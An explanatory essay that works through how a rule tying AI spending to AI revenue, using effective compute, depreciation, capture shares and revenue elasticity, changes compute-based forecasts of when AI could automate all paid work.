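# AI spending funded by AI revenue: how the reinvestment rule shapes forecasts of automation

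## Why do forecasts of AI automation need a rule for spending?

Forecasts of AI automation estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work that people now do for pay. Several of the best-known forecasts since 2020 are based on computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation such AI would need, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year in which they can afford enough. Projecting what developers can afford requires an assumption about how much firms, investors or governments will spend on AI each year.

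One possible rule is the reinvestment rule, which sets AI spending in each period to a fixed share of the revenue AI has already earned. The stock of chips then grows only as fast as sales of AI services allow. The better-known forecasts use looser assumptions. Some extend the recent growth of spending, and in others, investors pay now for returns that may be many years away. The choice of rule can move the forecast date of automation by a few years or by more than a decade.

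### From dollars to a date

Firms buy chips and the data centres that house them, and the dollar value of what they have in use for AI is AI capital (K). K rises when firms add new equipment faster than the old equipment wears out, and chips wear out fast. Early in 2025 an Nvidia H100, then the leading chip for training AI, cost about $30,000 and performed roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, according to *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI. At that price, each dollar spent on chips buys about 10¹⁸ operations a year, not counting the cost of cooling, power and networking.

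How much useful AI work those operations do also depends on the algorithms. If a better training method reaches the same performance with half the operations, each chip does twice as much useful work. Efficiency (A) is the amount of AI work that one dollar of AI capital does, so it rises with both better chips and better algorithms. Multiplying capital by efficiency gives effective compute, E = KA.

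Forecasters rely on this single measure of compute because the performance of AI models has followed it closely. Researchers have found that simple functions of compute predict how well a model will perform, and studies that *GATE* draws on estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. The measure leaves out data, and it represents all algorithmic progress with one multiplier, although a new method may help large models more than small ones. It also ignores that a better algorithm makes every installed chip more productive, while a better chip has no effect until somebody buys it. This difference in timing does little harm as long as spending grows steadily, because the average chip in use then trails the newest one by a constant factor and the growth rate is the same.

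Some forecasters count only the effective compute used in the largest single training run. The total stock is a better measure for questions about money, because firms need chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and the gap between the two can be wide. A comment on *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 at about $7 billion and cites an estimate of $400 million for training its GPT-4.5 model. If the largest run uses a constant fraction of the stock, both grow at the same rate.

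Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do, with harder tasks requiring more of it. Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do every task that people do for pay, whether or not firms use them for it yet. Its date therefore excludes the years a firm may need to reorganise its work around a system that could already replace its staff. In a compute-based forecast, full automation arrives when effective compute reaches the level that the hardest task requires.

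Nobody has measured how much compute full automation would need. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of them, and he thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible. His figures leave out any extra compute that physical work might need.

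Continuous growth rates turn a guess like this into a date. A quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^g each year, with e about 2.718. A rate of 0.35 means doubling about every two years, and a rate of 1.4 means roughly a fourfold rise every year. The time needed to cross a gap is the natural logarithm of the gap divided by the growth rate:

T = ln(required E / current E) / gE

Davidson's best guess is a ten-thousandfold gap, which has a natural logarithm of 9.21. If effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 1.4 a year, closing the gap takes 9.21/1.4, or about 6.6 years. At the same growth rate, his lowest and highest estimates of the gap would take 1.6 and 13 years to close.

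### How far spending moves the date

Because effective compute is a product, the continuous growth rates of its two parts add:

gE = gK + gA

Spending and efficiency gains can therefore substitute for each other. The rate of 1.4 in the example is about what efficiency gains alone have contributed recently. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* uses Epoch AI's trend estimates, in which each year algorithms become about three times as efficient (a rate of 1.10) and chips deliver 35% to 60% more computation per dollar (0.30 at the low end). At those rates, the wait is 6.6 years if firms only replace worn-out chips, so that AI capital never grows.

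Earlier forecasters expected efficiency to rise much more slowly. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half, for a combined rate of about 0.55. The table compares this slow pace with the fast one for the same ten-thousandfold gap and three paths of AI capital: flat, doubling every two years (0.35), and growing 2.5-fold a year (0.92), roughly as fast as companies' spending on training has grown.

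| Growth of efficiency | AI capital flat | AI capital at 0.35 a year | AI capital at 0.92 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 a year | 16.7 years | 10.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.4 a year | 6.6 years | 5.3 years | 4.0 years |

With slow efficiency growth, the difference between flat and fast-growing capital is worth ten and a half years. With fast efficiency growth it is worth 2.6. In general, holding capital flat instead of letting it grow at gK delays the crossing by

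ln(gap) × gK / (gA × (gA + gK))

and doubling gA cuts that delay by more than half. Anyone who expects algorithms to go on improving threefold a year can afford to be fairly careless about spending; somebody who expects that pace to fade cannot.

The table probably understates the role of money, because firms improve efficiency by paying researchers and running experiments. In many growth models, including *GATE*, the pace of improvement depends on the research budget, so a rule that holds down spending also slows efficiency gains. Chips and algorithms may also approach physical or mathematical limits, in which case more of any further growth would have to come from buying hardware.

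### Four rules for the money

The simplest rule assumes that spending will keep growing at its past rate. It doesn't explain why anyone would supply the money, and this matters more as spending compounds. A budget of $1 billion that grows 2.5-fold a year reaches $1 trillion in about seven and a half years.

Some forecasters cap AI spending at a share of economic output. Cotra's report, written while she worked at Open Philanthropy, is the standard early example. Her target was "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's, which is a looser milestone than full automation. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and estimated the training compute needed from the computation that went into producing one. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ operations, based on what one brain does between birth and age 32,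 to about 10⁴¹, based on all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She put most of her weight on estimates in between, which combined the brain's processing speed with what was known about training neural networks.

The forecast also depended on how much developers could spend. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this cost would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she based the ceiling on past megaprojects. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts peak spending at 0.4% of American GDP for the Manhattan Project and around 0.8% for the Apollo programme, so 1% is slightly above both. American GDP was a little over $20 trillion in 2020, and Cotra assumed it would grow 3% a year, so spending would reach the ceiling shortly after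 2040. Its growth rate would then fall from 0.35 to 0.03 a year, and further progress would depend almost entirely on efficiency.

Her median date was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, with about an 8% chance before 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a blog essay of February 2026, she came close on both spending and the price of computation, but algorithms improved by about 200% a year, against the 30% she had assumed. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then lowered the rate because she doubted that progress on harder problems would be as fast, but it was faster. As a continuous growth rate, the improvement was 1.10 a year, against her figure of about 0.26, and an error that large outweighs most mistakes a forecaster could make about spending.

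Later forecasts have kept her chain but changed what goes into it. Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy added a feedback in which AI speeds up AI research. The LessWrong post *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* then put Epoch AI's measured trends into Davidson's model, which moved the forecast date of full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. A higher estimate of how much research work existing AI could already do moved it to about 2030. The post also slowed the growth of compute from 2025 onwards, on the reasoning that the spending trend could last only until about 2030. After that, each leading company would have to find hundreds of billions of dollars for its next data centres, which the post considered unlikely unless AI looked very close to matching people at everything. The adjustment is sensible, but it was set by hand, from a judgement about what investors will believe, and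 a different judgement would give a different date.

Under the foresight rule, that judgement becomes part of the mathematics. Someone chooses current AI spending to maximise value over the whole future, given known or expected returns. In *GATE*, a single planner maximises the present value of everything people will ever consume. If full automation would make the economy many times richer, the planner has reason to spend heavily on it long before AI revenue could cover the cost. Epoch AI describes the model's results as forecasts conditional on the user's assumptions, not as its own predictions.

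The reinvestment rule instead bases spending on the revenue AI has already earned, with nothing added for what it might earn later. Spending is I = sR, where R is that revenue and s is the share reinvested. The rule excludes outside money, meaning debt, new equity, and profits from other businesses. Cotra's trend relied on outside money. Part of her case for the trend was that the big technology companies each held around $100 billion in cash, mostly from selling things other than AI, and could borrow several times as much.

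Economists have long used a similar shortcut for whole economies, assuming that people save a constant fraction of income regardless of future conditions. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, apply it to machines that can build more machines: the stock grows by the saved share of what the machines produce, minus what wears out. They note that real savers would respond to changing returns, and might save more or less as automation raised interest rates. The same objection applies to a fixed reinvestment share. An AI company that expected full automation would be unlikely to keep spending the same fraction of its sales, and lenders would be eager to lend to it.

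The rule is still useful as a limiting case because it removes investors' beliefs from the forecast. It leaves a loop that anyone can check against company accounts, in which chips generate revenue and part of that revenue buys more chips. A forecast that uses the rule estimates when full automation would arrive if AI had to earn money before anyone could spend it.

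## What exactly does the reinvestment rule say?

The reinvestment rule consists of two equations, one for spending and one for the stock of equipment that the spending builds up:

I = sR

K′ = sR − δK

Under the reinvestment rule, firms spend a share s of each year's AI revenue R on AI, so AI spending is I = sR. In the basic form of the rule, all of this spending goes on equipment and none on research. A fraction δ of the old equipment wears out each year, so the yearly change in AI capital K is K′ = sR − δK.

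Suppose firms own $100 billion of AI capital, it earns $100 billion over the year, s is 0.6 and δ is 0.25. Firms spend $60 billion on new AI capital, $25 billion of the old capital wears out, and the year ends with $135 billion. This assumes the new capital earns nothing until the year is over. If it starts earning as soon as firms buy it, at the same $1 of revenue a year per $1 of capital, AI capital grows continuously at a rate of 0.35 a year and reaches about $142 billion.

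Growth after the first year depends on revenue. If each dollar of capital keeps earning a dollar a year, revenue in the second year is $135 billion and capital reaches about $182 billion. If revenue instead stays at $100 billion, spending stays at $60 billion while wear grows with the amount of capital. Capital can then never pass $240 billion, because replacing worn-out chips would use all of that spending. In general, capital grows only while each dollar of it earns more than δ/s, or about 42 cents a year with these numbers.

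The right value of δ depends on whether the modeller counts old chips at their purchase price or at today's prices. In its documentation for *GATE*, Epoch AI uses 30% a year, because the graphics processors in the Titan supercomputer lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That figure covers only breakage. Chips also lose market value as better ones arrive, and *GATE* initially assumes that computation per dollar improves by 27.5% a year. A modeller who uses purchase prices, as the worked year does, can leave this loss out of δ. Using today's prices means adding it, which brings δ to nearly 0.58.

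The equations also assume that the price of equipment stays the same however much firms buy. In *GATE*, expansion costs more the faster it goes. With the default settings, $60 billion would buy only about $28 billion of equipment in the worked year, and capital would end at about $103 billion. Those settings seem to overstate the cost of fast growth in the recent past. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. By *GATE*'s cost equation, growth at that pace would cost about thirty times the value of the existing stock every year.

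### Where the revenue comes from

The two equations need a third one for revenue. A simple version starts from the wages that firms would otherwise pay for the work AI does:

R = c × f(E) × W

W is the yearly wage bill for all work, and f(E) is the fraction of that bill for tasks that AI now does. The capture share, c, is the fraction of those wages that AI sellers receive as revenue. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do, but f counts only the tasks that customers have handed over, so slow adoption keeps it lower. Using a round figure of $50 trillion for the world's wage bill, AI sellers would earn the worked year's $100 billion if AI did 2% of paid work and they captured a tenth of its wage value.

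The steepness of f determines the revenue elasticity, ε, which is the percentage rise in revenue when effective compute rises by 1%. Because E = KA, better algorithms and chips can raise revenue even when AI capital doesn't grow.

The capture share, c, is well below 1 because customers switch to AI to save money and because other companies take part of what customers pay. If customers pay 30 cents for work that used to cost a dollar in wages, and a third of that payment reaches the AI sellers, c is 0.1. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) examines how much OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their valuations, and a lot depends on what share of customers' spending reaches them. Firms that control factories or distribution may keep the profits from a technology somebody else invented. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue passed through the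 marketplaces of cloud companies, which took about 16% of those sales in fees.

Price competition can lower the capture share even as people use AI more. On a platform run by the cloud company Vercel, the number of tokens (the word-sized pieces of text that models process) going through OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026. The value of that usage at published prices grew by only about 15%, according to Peterson. This is one month on one platform, and the gap may only reflect customers moving to cheaper models. Still, a forecaster who expected revenue to rise in step with use would have greatly overestimated its growth.

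Substituting the revenue equation into the rule gives

K′ = s × c × f(KA) × W − δK

The reinvestment share s and the capture share c appear only as a product, so halving either one slows the loop by the same amount. Company accounts give some guide to s, but the evidence for c is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues cite online experiments that asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots. The estimated benefit was substantially larger than the firms' revenues, which suggests a small capture share, but it measures consumers' enjoyment, not wages saved at work. The revenue equation leaves out that enjoyment, as well as any income from advertising or from services that nobody was previously paid to provide.

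### Choices that change the loop

Modellers can follow the rule and still disagree about what counts as revenue, who spends it and when. The table applies the main options to the worked year, changing one choice at a time.

| Version of the rule | Spending on equipment | AI capital at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, I = sR | $60 billion | $135 billion |
| Running costs of $40 billion come off revenue first | $36 billion | $111 billion |
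| A fifth of the spending pays for research staff | $48 billion | $123 billion |
| The reinvestment share rises to 0.9 | $90 billion | $165 billion |
| Spending follows last year's revenue of $50 billion | $30 billion | $105 billion |
| Investors add a dollar for each dollar of revenue | $160 billion | $235 billion |

Revenue is the simplest base, but a firm can't reinvest money that it has already spent on electricity and customer support. Operating profit subtracts too much, because it also deducts research and training, which are part of the spending the rule is meant to set. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on nearly $4.6 billion of revenue, so a rule based on operating profit would have set its investment at zero. The consistent base is revenue minus the cost of serving customers. If that cost is a steady fraction of revenue, subtracting it is equivalent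 to using a smaller s. The subtraction matters more when prices fall faster than costs, because the money available for chips then shrinks while sales may still be growing.

The equations fit a single company or the whole industry, but revenue differs between the two. A company can grow by taking customers from a rival, which doesn't increase the industry's total. Adding up companies' sales also double-counts payments between them. If a customer pays a software company $10 for an AI tool, the software company might pay a laboratory $5 for its model, and the laboratory might pay $3 to rent chips. The three companies' sales then total $18, although the customer paid only $10. Peterson avoids this problem by counting only the final customer's spending.

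The industry's chips also include many that the best-known labs don't use, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which describes its estimates as more tentative than Epoch's usual data. A loop fitted to OpenAI's accounts therefore leaves out much of the equipment that a forecast of effective compute should count.

Firms also have to divide their money between equipment and people, and their chips between research, training and serving users. In its breakdowns of spending at Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, Epoch AI separates research computing from other computing and, where the data allow, from staff. Salaries add nothing to K, although they may raise A. Research chips count in K but earn nothing until a better model goes on sale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in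 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments.

Chips that serve users earn money immediately, but some tasks may need a great many of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* assumes by default that matching one worker on the hardest task takes 10²⁴ operations a year with 2025 algorithms, which would require about $1 million of chips at early 2025 prices. With δ at 0.25, wear alone would cost $250,000 a year, more than most salaries. Epoch AI allows for a hundredfold error in either direction, so the chips could cost as little as $10,000 or as much as $100 million. Near the middle or top of that range, AI sellers could have a system that does the task and still earn nothing from it, so f(E) should leave such tasks out until they become cheap enough to sell.

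Real reinvestment shares change over time, though a constant share is convenient to assume. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a break in 2023, when leading technology companies such as Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft substantially increased their capital spending on AI. The paper compares capital spending with a company's total revenue, so it can't give a value for s, but it makes a fixed share harder to defend. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), a firm chooses how much data and computing to put into training to maximise its profit, and the share follows from that choice instead of being assumed.

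Under the rule, the reinvested share s can change, as long as the change depends on past events. For example, firms might reinvest more after a year of fast sales growth. If s rises because managers expect AI to earn more in the future, the model is in effect using the foresight rule.

If the rule includes a lag, spending depends on earlier revenue, so I(t) = sR(t − τ), where τ is the time between committing money and earning revenue from what it bought. When revenue is growing, the lag slows the reinvestment loop because firms base their budgets on earlier, smaller revenue.

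Outside money can enter as a multiple of revenue, m, which makes spending (s + m)R. This is the same rule with a larger share, which can now exceed 1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described a business that would need such a multiple. According to the online essay *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, he described each model as earning about twice what it cost to train, while the next one may cost ten times as much. A $1 billion model would then earn $2 billion, and its successor would cost $10 billion. Even if the company reinvested all its revenue, investors would have to provide $8 billion, so m would be 4. The equations don't explain why investors would agree to that, or for how many generations of models.

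### Rules that look similar

The Solow growth model, the standard textbook account of how economies accumulate capital, has an equation of the same form, in which σ is the constant saving rate and Y is everything the economy produces:

K′ = σY − δK

In the Solow model, an economy that produces $20 trillion a year and saves a fifth of it has $4 trillion to invest, compared with the $60 billion in the worked example. That money could fund AI before AI earned any revenue, whereas under the reinvestment rule, AI with no revenue gets no new chips. The Solow model doesn't determine how much of the saving goes to AI. In *GATE*, a planner decides this by dividing world output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI.

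The two rules converge as AI does more of the economy's work. If AI did all the work and its sellers captured the full value, AI revenue R would equal total output Y. This case is close to the self-building machines in Trammell and Korinek.

The names that economists use can hide the distinction. Cunningham and colleagues make what they call a "Solow-like" assumption, that a 1% rise in output raises the yearly additions to chips and data by 1%. They let output mean either GDP, which makes the assumption Solow saving, or a single AI company's revenue, which makes it the reinvestment rule with a constant share and no wear. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also has a loop in which "higher output finances further research", but it uses the output of the whole economy, so the funding isn't limited to what AI companies earn.

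Spending may also jump when a new system shows that AI can do something investors had doubted. *GATE* has an optional setting that models this. In Epoch AI's example, investors initially think there is a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. When AI passes the halfway mark, they rule out the first possibility and raise the chance of full automation to 45%. When it passes 80%, they become certain of full automation. They spend more as they become more confident.

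Under the reinvestment rule, demonstrating a new AI capability does not increase AI spending until someone pays for it. If investors were watching for an AI system that could do an accountant's whole job, spending would rise on the day it launched, but under the rule spending would rise only after accountancy firms bought it. Spending driven by investors' expectations and spending driven by revenue are hard to tell apart in data when sales quickly follow a launch, but a long gap between launch and adoption would distinguish them.

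Staged investment is easier to mistake for the rule. Investors provide money in rounds and decide on each round after seeing the results of the last one. According to the announcements that Peterson collects, Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025, when its sales were running at more than $5 billion a year, $30 billion in February 2026 at $14 billion a year, and $65 billion in May 2026 at more than $47 billion a year. Outside money grew with revenue, as it would with a multiple m. But the multiple fell from about 2.6 to 2.1 and then 1.4, and the investors were buying a share of future profits, which they judged partly from past sales.

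Staged investment also responds differently to disappointing results. If revenue halves, the rule halves spending, but investors might refuse to fund another round, or might ignore the bad year because the latest model was impressive. A forecast that treats staged investment as a fixed multiple of revenue leaves out both possibilities.

### Three hard cases

A search company that pays for its AI data centres out of advertising profits is using outside money. The money never leaves the company, but it comes from another business. The classification gets harder if AI improves the search engine and brings in more advertising. A workable test is how much revenue the company would lose if it switched off its AI systems. That amount is AI revenue, and the rest of the advertising income is outside money.

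By this test, advertisements inside a chatbot count as AI revenue, because they couldn't exist without the chatbot. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its advertising pilot had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue within six weeks. Peterson leaves advertising out of his calculation, but he is asking whether customers' spending on AI software and services could support the company's valuation. Outsiders can rarely apply the test to a search engine that existed long before its AI features, because company accounts seldom separate the revenue from those features. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) calls AI laboratories a particularly opaque part of the industry. Some, such as Google DeepMind, belong to much larger companies, and others are private and don't publish their financial results.

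A laboratory might borrow against contracts for next year. The customers have signed, but the laboratory hasn't yet done the work, so the revenue isn't earned and the loan is outside money. The loan mainly affects timing. Suppose the firms in the worked year borrow $30 billion at 10% interest and end the year with $165 billion of capital. If each dollar of capital still earns a dollar, they have $99 billion to reinvest in the second year, or $66 billion after repaying the loan with interest. Capital then reaches about $190 billion, against $182 billion without the loan, because the chips bought with the loan earned more than the interest and the wear.

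If the contracts fall through, the laboratory still owes the money, and next year's spending falls below the level the rule gives. Commitments to buy computing capacity create the same risk without a loan. Peterson cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, roughly 80% of which it couldn't cancel or had to pay whether or not it used the capacity. A company with such obligations can't cut its spending in proportion to a fall in revenue.

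The last case is a chip maker that invests in its own customer. According to the market research company IDC (2026), Nvidia committed $30 billion to the financing that OpenAI announced in February 2026 and is also OpenAI's main supplier of chips. For OpenAI, this is new equity and therefore outside money. When OpenAI spends it on chips, Nvidia records a sale, but that sale isn't AI revenue for the industry, because no final customer has paid for anything AI did. If a modeller counted it as revenue and applied s to it, the model would spend the same money on chips twice.

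Yet the chip maker's money may have come from AI's customers. Suppose a laboratory spends $60 billion of its revenue on chips, half the price is profit for the chip maker, and the chip maker invests all of that profit in the laboratory. The laboratory spends the $30 billion on more chips, gets $15 billion back, and so on, until it has $120 billion of chips at list price. Customers paid for all of it, and the laboratory in effect got a 50% discount in exchange for shares. Half of those chips count as bought with outside money if the modeller draws the boundary around the laboratory alone, but none do if the boundary includes the chip maker.

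## Why does spending follow an S-curve?

Under the reinvestment rule, AI spending can grow only as fast as AI capital earns money. While customers still have plenty of work to hand over to AI, sales grow as fast as the stock of chips and spending compounds. Once AI sellers collect most of what customers will ever pay, extra chips earn less and spending levels off. Spending therefore follows an S-curve, starting almost flat, steepening and then flattening again. How steep the curve gets depends mostly on the revenue elasticity, ε, which measures how fast revenue rises with effective compute.

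### If every dollar of capital keeps earning the same

In the simplest case, each dollar of AI capital earns r dollars a year however much capital there is. Revenue is then rK, and the rule gives AI capital a constant growth rate:

gK = sr − δ

With the worked year's values of r = 1, s = 0.6 and δ = 0.25, that rate is 0.35 a year. The loop runs only if sr is larger than δ. Otherwise firms reinvest too little to replace the chips that wear out.

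Wear subtracts a fixed amount from the growth rate, so modest changes in earnings have large effects. If each dollar of capital earned 50 cents, growth would fall to 0.05 a year and capital would take 14 years to double. If each earned two dollars, growth would be 0.95 a year and capital would multiply about 2.6-fold annually. Halving the share of revenue reinvested, s, slows growth as much as halving earnings per dollar of capital, r. Firms that reinvest 60% of revenue multiply their capital tenfold in 6.6 years, while firms that reinvest 30% need 46 years.

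### When revenue rises more slowly than compute

Customers usually buy the most valuable uses of a technology first, so later sales tend to bring in less. Suppose ε is 0.5, so quadrupling effective compute only doubles revenue. If efficiency stays constant and $100 billion of capital earns $100 billion a year, then $400 billion earns $200 billion a year. By then capital's growth has slowed to 0.05 a year, and it stops at $576 billion, where reinvested revenue is just enough to replace worn-out chips.

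Rising efficiency keeps the loop going because it makes the chips that firms already own earn more. If capital grows too fast, revenue per dollar falls and slows it down. If capital grows too slowly, revenue per dollar rises and speeds it up. The two settle where revenue and capital grow at the same rate. Revenue grows at ε(gK + gA), so the settled rate solves gK = ε(gK + gA):

gK = ε × gA / (1 − ε)

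gE = gA / (1 − ε)

The reinvestment share doesn't appear in either formula. As with saving in the Solow model, a higher share gives firms more capital at every date but doesn't raise long-run growth. The table uses an efficiency growth rate of 0.7 a year, half the recent pace, and a ten-thousandfold gap in effective compute, which was Davidson's best guess for full automation.

| Revenue elasticity | Growth of AI capital | Growth of effective compute | Years to close the gap |
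|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 6.6 |
| 0.75 | 2.10 | 2.80 | 3.3 |

The last row is hard to believe. At a continuous growth rate of 2.10 a year, capital multiplies about eightfold every year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. Chip production would limit the reinvestment loop before revenue did.

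A lower reinvestment share still delays full automation, by an amount that is easy to work out. On the settled path, effective compute depends on the product of s and A, so cutting s in half has the same effect as cutting efficiency in half. Efficiency then needs one doubling to make up the loss. In general, cutting the share from s1 to s2 delays every threshold of effective compute by

ln(s1/s2) / gA

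At gA = 0.7, halving the share s delays full automation by about one year, whether it was five years away or thirty. At the recent pace of 1.4, the delay is six months. The delay builds up gradually. With gA at 0.7 and ε at 0.5, if firms halve s today, they reach the effective compute they would otherwise have had in three years about eight months late, and the delay approaches a full year only later.

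Because s and c appear only as a product, the formula also gives the effect of an error in c. If AI sellers captured 1% of the wage value of AI's work instead of 10%, every threshold would arrive only 3.3 years later.

The formula assumes that a smaller budget doesn't slow efficiency growth. If halving s also slowed gA from 0.7 to 0.6, because firms paid for fewer researchers and experiments, the ten-thousandfold gap would take 8.8 years to close instead of 6.6, and the delay would be longer for more distant thresholds.

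### How the loop can fail to start

With ε below 1, a small stock of chips earns a lot per dollar, so the reinvestment loop always starts. With ε above 1, each dollar of capital earns more as the industry grows, and a small industry may never earn enough to replace its equipment.

Suppose revenue is proportional to the square of capital, R = bK², with b set so that $100 billion of capital still earns $100 billion. Capital grows at sbK − δ, which is zero when

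K = δ / (sb)

With the usual numbers, an industry must start with more than about $42 billion of capital to grow. An industry with $40 billion earns $16 billion, reinvests $9.6 billion and loses $10 billion to wear. It shrinks slowly at first, and after ten years it has about $28 billion left. An industry with $50 billion earns $25 billion, reinvests $15 billion and loses $12.5 billion, so it grows.

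Above the threshold, growth accelerates. Starting from $100 billion, the formula gives infinite capital after 2.2 years, so revenue can't follow the square of capital for long. Researchers use formal growth models to study when such runaway growth could last.

Efficiency growth lowers the threshold. If revenue depends on the square of effective compute, the threshold falls in inverse proportion to the square of A, or roughly fourfold a year at gA = 0.7. An industry with only $10 billion of capital, a quarter of the threshold, would lose at most 22% of it a year to wear, so the threshold would drop below its remaining capital within 15 months. If only chips improved, at 0.3 a year, this could take about four years. A starting threshold can therefore stop the loop permanently only if efficiency stalls.

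Cheaper chips can also restart a loop that has stopped. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a plateau in which AI earns too little to pay for further scaling. According to the essay, chips get 30% to 40% cheaper each year, so after ten years the same training would cost about a twentieth as much.

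Investors can shorten the wait with outside money. An industry with $10 billion of chips needs another $32 billion to reach the threshold, after which it can fund itself. If investors put in only $20 billion, the industry has $30 billion of chips and starts shrinking again. Keeping a $20 billion industry from shrinking would take $2.6 billion a year indefinitely. In this model, outside money changes the long-run path only if it carries the industry past the threshold or sustains it until efficiency growth lowers the threshold.

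### Does doubling the chips more than double the revenue?

The main argument for an elasticity above 1 is that a company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Better training improves every copy in use, whereas training a person improves only one worker. In Epoch AI's formula, doubling the chips that serve customers doubles the number of copies and therefore output. Spending more on training can also let each copy do the same work with less computing. For instance, a company can use a large model's answers to train a smaller, cheaper one, a technique called distillation. A company can also train a model less and use more computing to run it, as when a weaker model tries a problem many times and a checker picks the best attempt.

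If ten times the training compute saves 10ˣ times the serving compute, then

output ∝ serving compute × (training compute)ˣ

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests x is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, doubling both training and serving compute quadruples output. Firms can trade one kind of compute for the other only over a few orders of magnitude, but Epoch AI shows that a firm can still get increasing returns if it keeps the ratio of training to serving compute within fixed limits. Those returns must end eventually, because otherwise, with enough chips, producing one token would take less than a single arithmetic operation.

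Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 in the prospectus for its share sale, fit the argument. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent 2.3 times as much on serving customers in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, and earned 14 times as much revenue. At least two-thirds of its compute went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Better models would explain why revenue grew faster than the cost of serving customers, but so would a shortage of chips, because a company with more customers than it can serve has little reason to cut prices.

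Epoch AI's argument concerns output and sets price changes aside, but the reinvestment rule depends on revenue. Suppose doubling the chips quadruples output. If the extra supply halves the price of AI work, revenue doubles and ε is exactly 1. If the price falls by more than half, ε is below 1 despite strongly increasing returns in output. If the value of AI work lagged behind its use as much as it did in one month on Vercel's platform, quadrupling output would raise revenue by only about a third, and ε would be 0.4.

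Competition pushes prices down, and so do the companies' own improvements. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, so it would have to sell about 67% more tasks to keep the same revenue. 80,000 Hours accepts that competition and the declining value of extra AI both work against increasing returns, but argues that neither has been strong enough to prevent them so far. AI is still a small part of the economy, and the few leading companies can charge high prices as long as their models stay clearly ahead. If progress slowed, rivals could catch up fairly quickly, and the leading companies could no longer charge those prices.

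Company figures give a rough check, because dividing the logarithm of the factor by which revenue grew by the logarithm of the factor by which compute grew gives an elasticity. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), says that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025, while annual recurring revenue went from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. She describes the company as a loop in which revenue pays for the next round of compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that leading AI companies have been adding three to four times as much compute each year and earning four to five times as much revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was up 1,368% on a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs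 were up 300%.

| Companies and period | Rise in revenue | Rise in compute | Elasticity to compute | Elasticity to effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 10-fold | 9.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Leading companies, each year | 4.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Anthropic, spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 14.7-fold | 4-fold | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The last column counts better algorithms as extra compute, using Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold improvement each year. For Anthropic it also adds 35% for cheaper chips, because the company reports its compute in dollars. The adjustment is large enough to explain why people looking at the same companies disagree about whether there are increasing returns. Revenue has risen at least as fast as the number of chips, but generally more slowly than the amount of AI work those chips can do.

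The Anthropic figure probably overstates the elasticity for the industry, because part of its growth may have come from rivals' customers. Tom's Hardware also reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 early in 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company links to capacity it ordered 12 to 18 months earlier. The compute bill was already fixed when demand surged, so the ratio jumped. The OpenAI figure is also hard to interpret, since a company buys chips partly because it expects sales to grow, and some customers would have signed up without any new chips. An elasticity between 0.5 and 1 seems most reasonable for the industry. In that range, the settled growth formula applies but the starting threshold doesn't.

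Efficiency gains are another possible source of increasing returns. According to research cited by 80,000 Hours, each doubling of investment in chip development has coincided with about a fivefold increase in computing power. If that continued, reinvested revenue would raise A as well as K, and the loop would be stronger than ε alone implies. But the money has to go to chip designers and factories, and AI companies may not benefit for years.

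### Where the curve levels off

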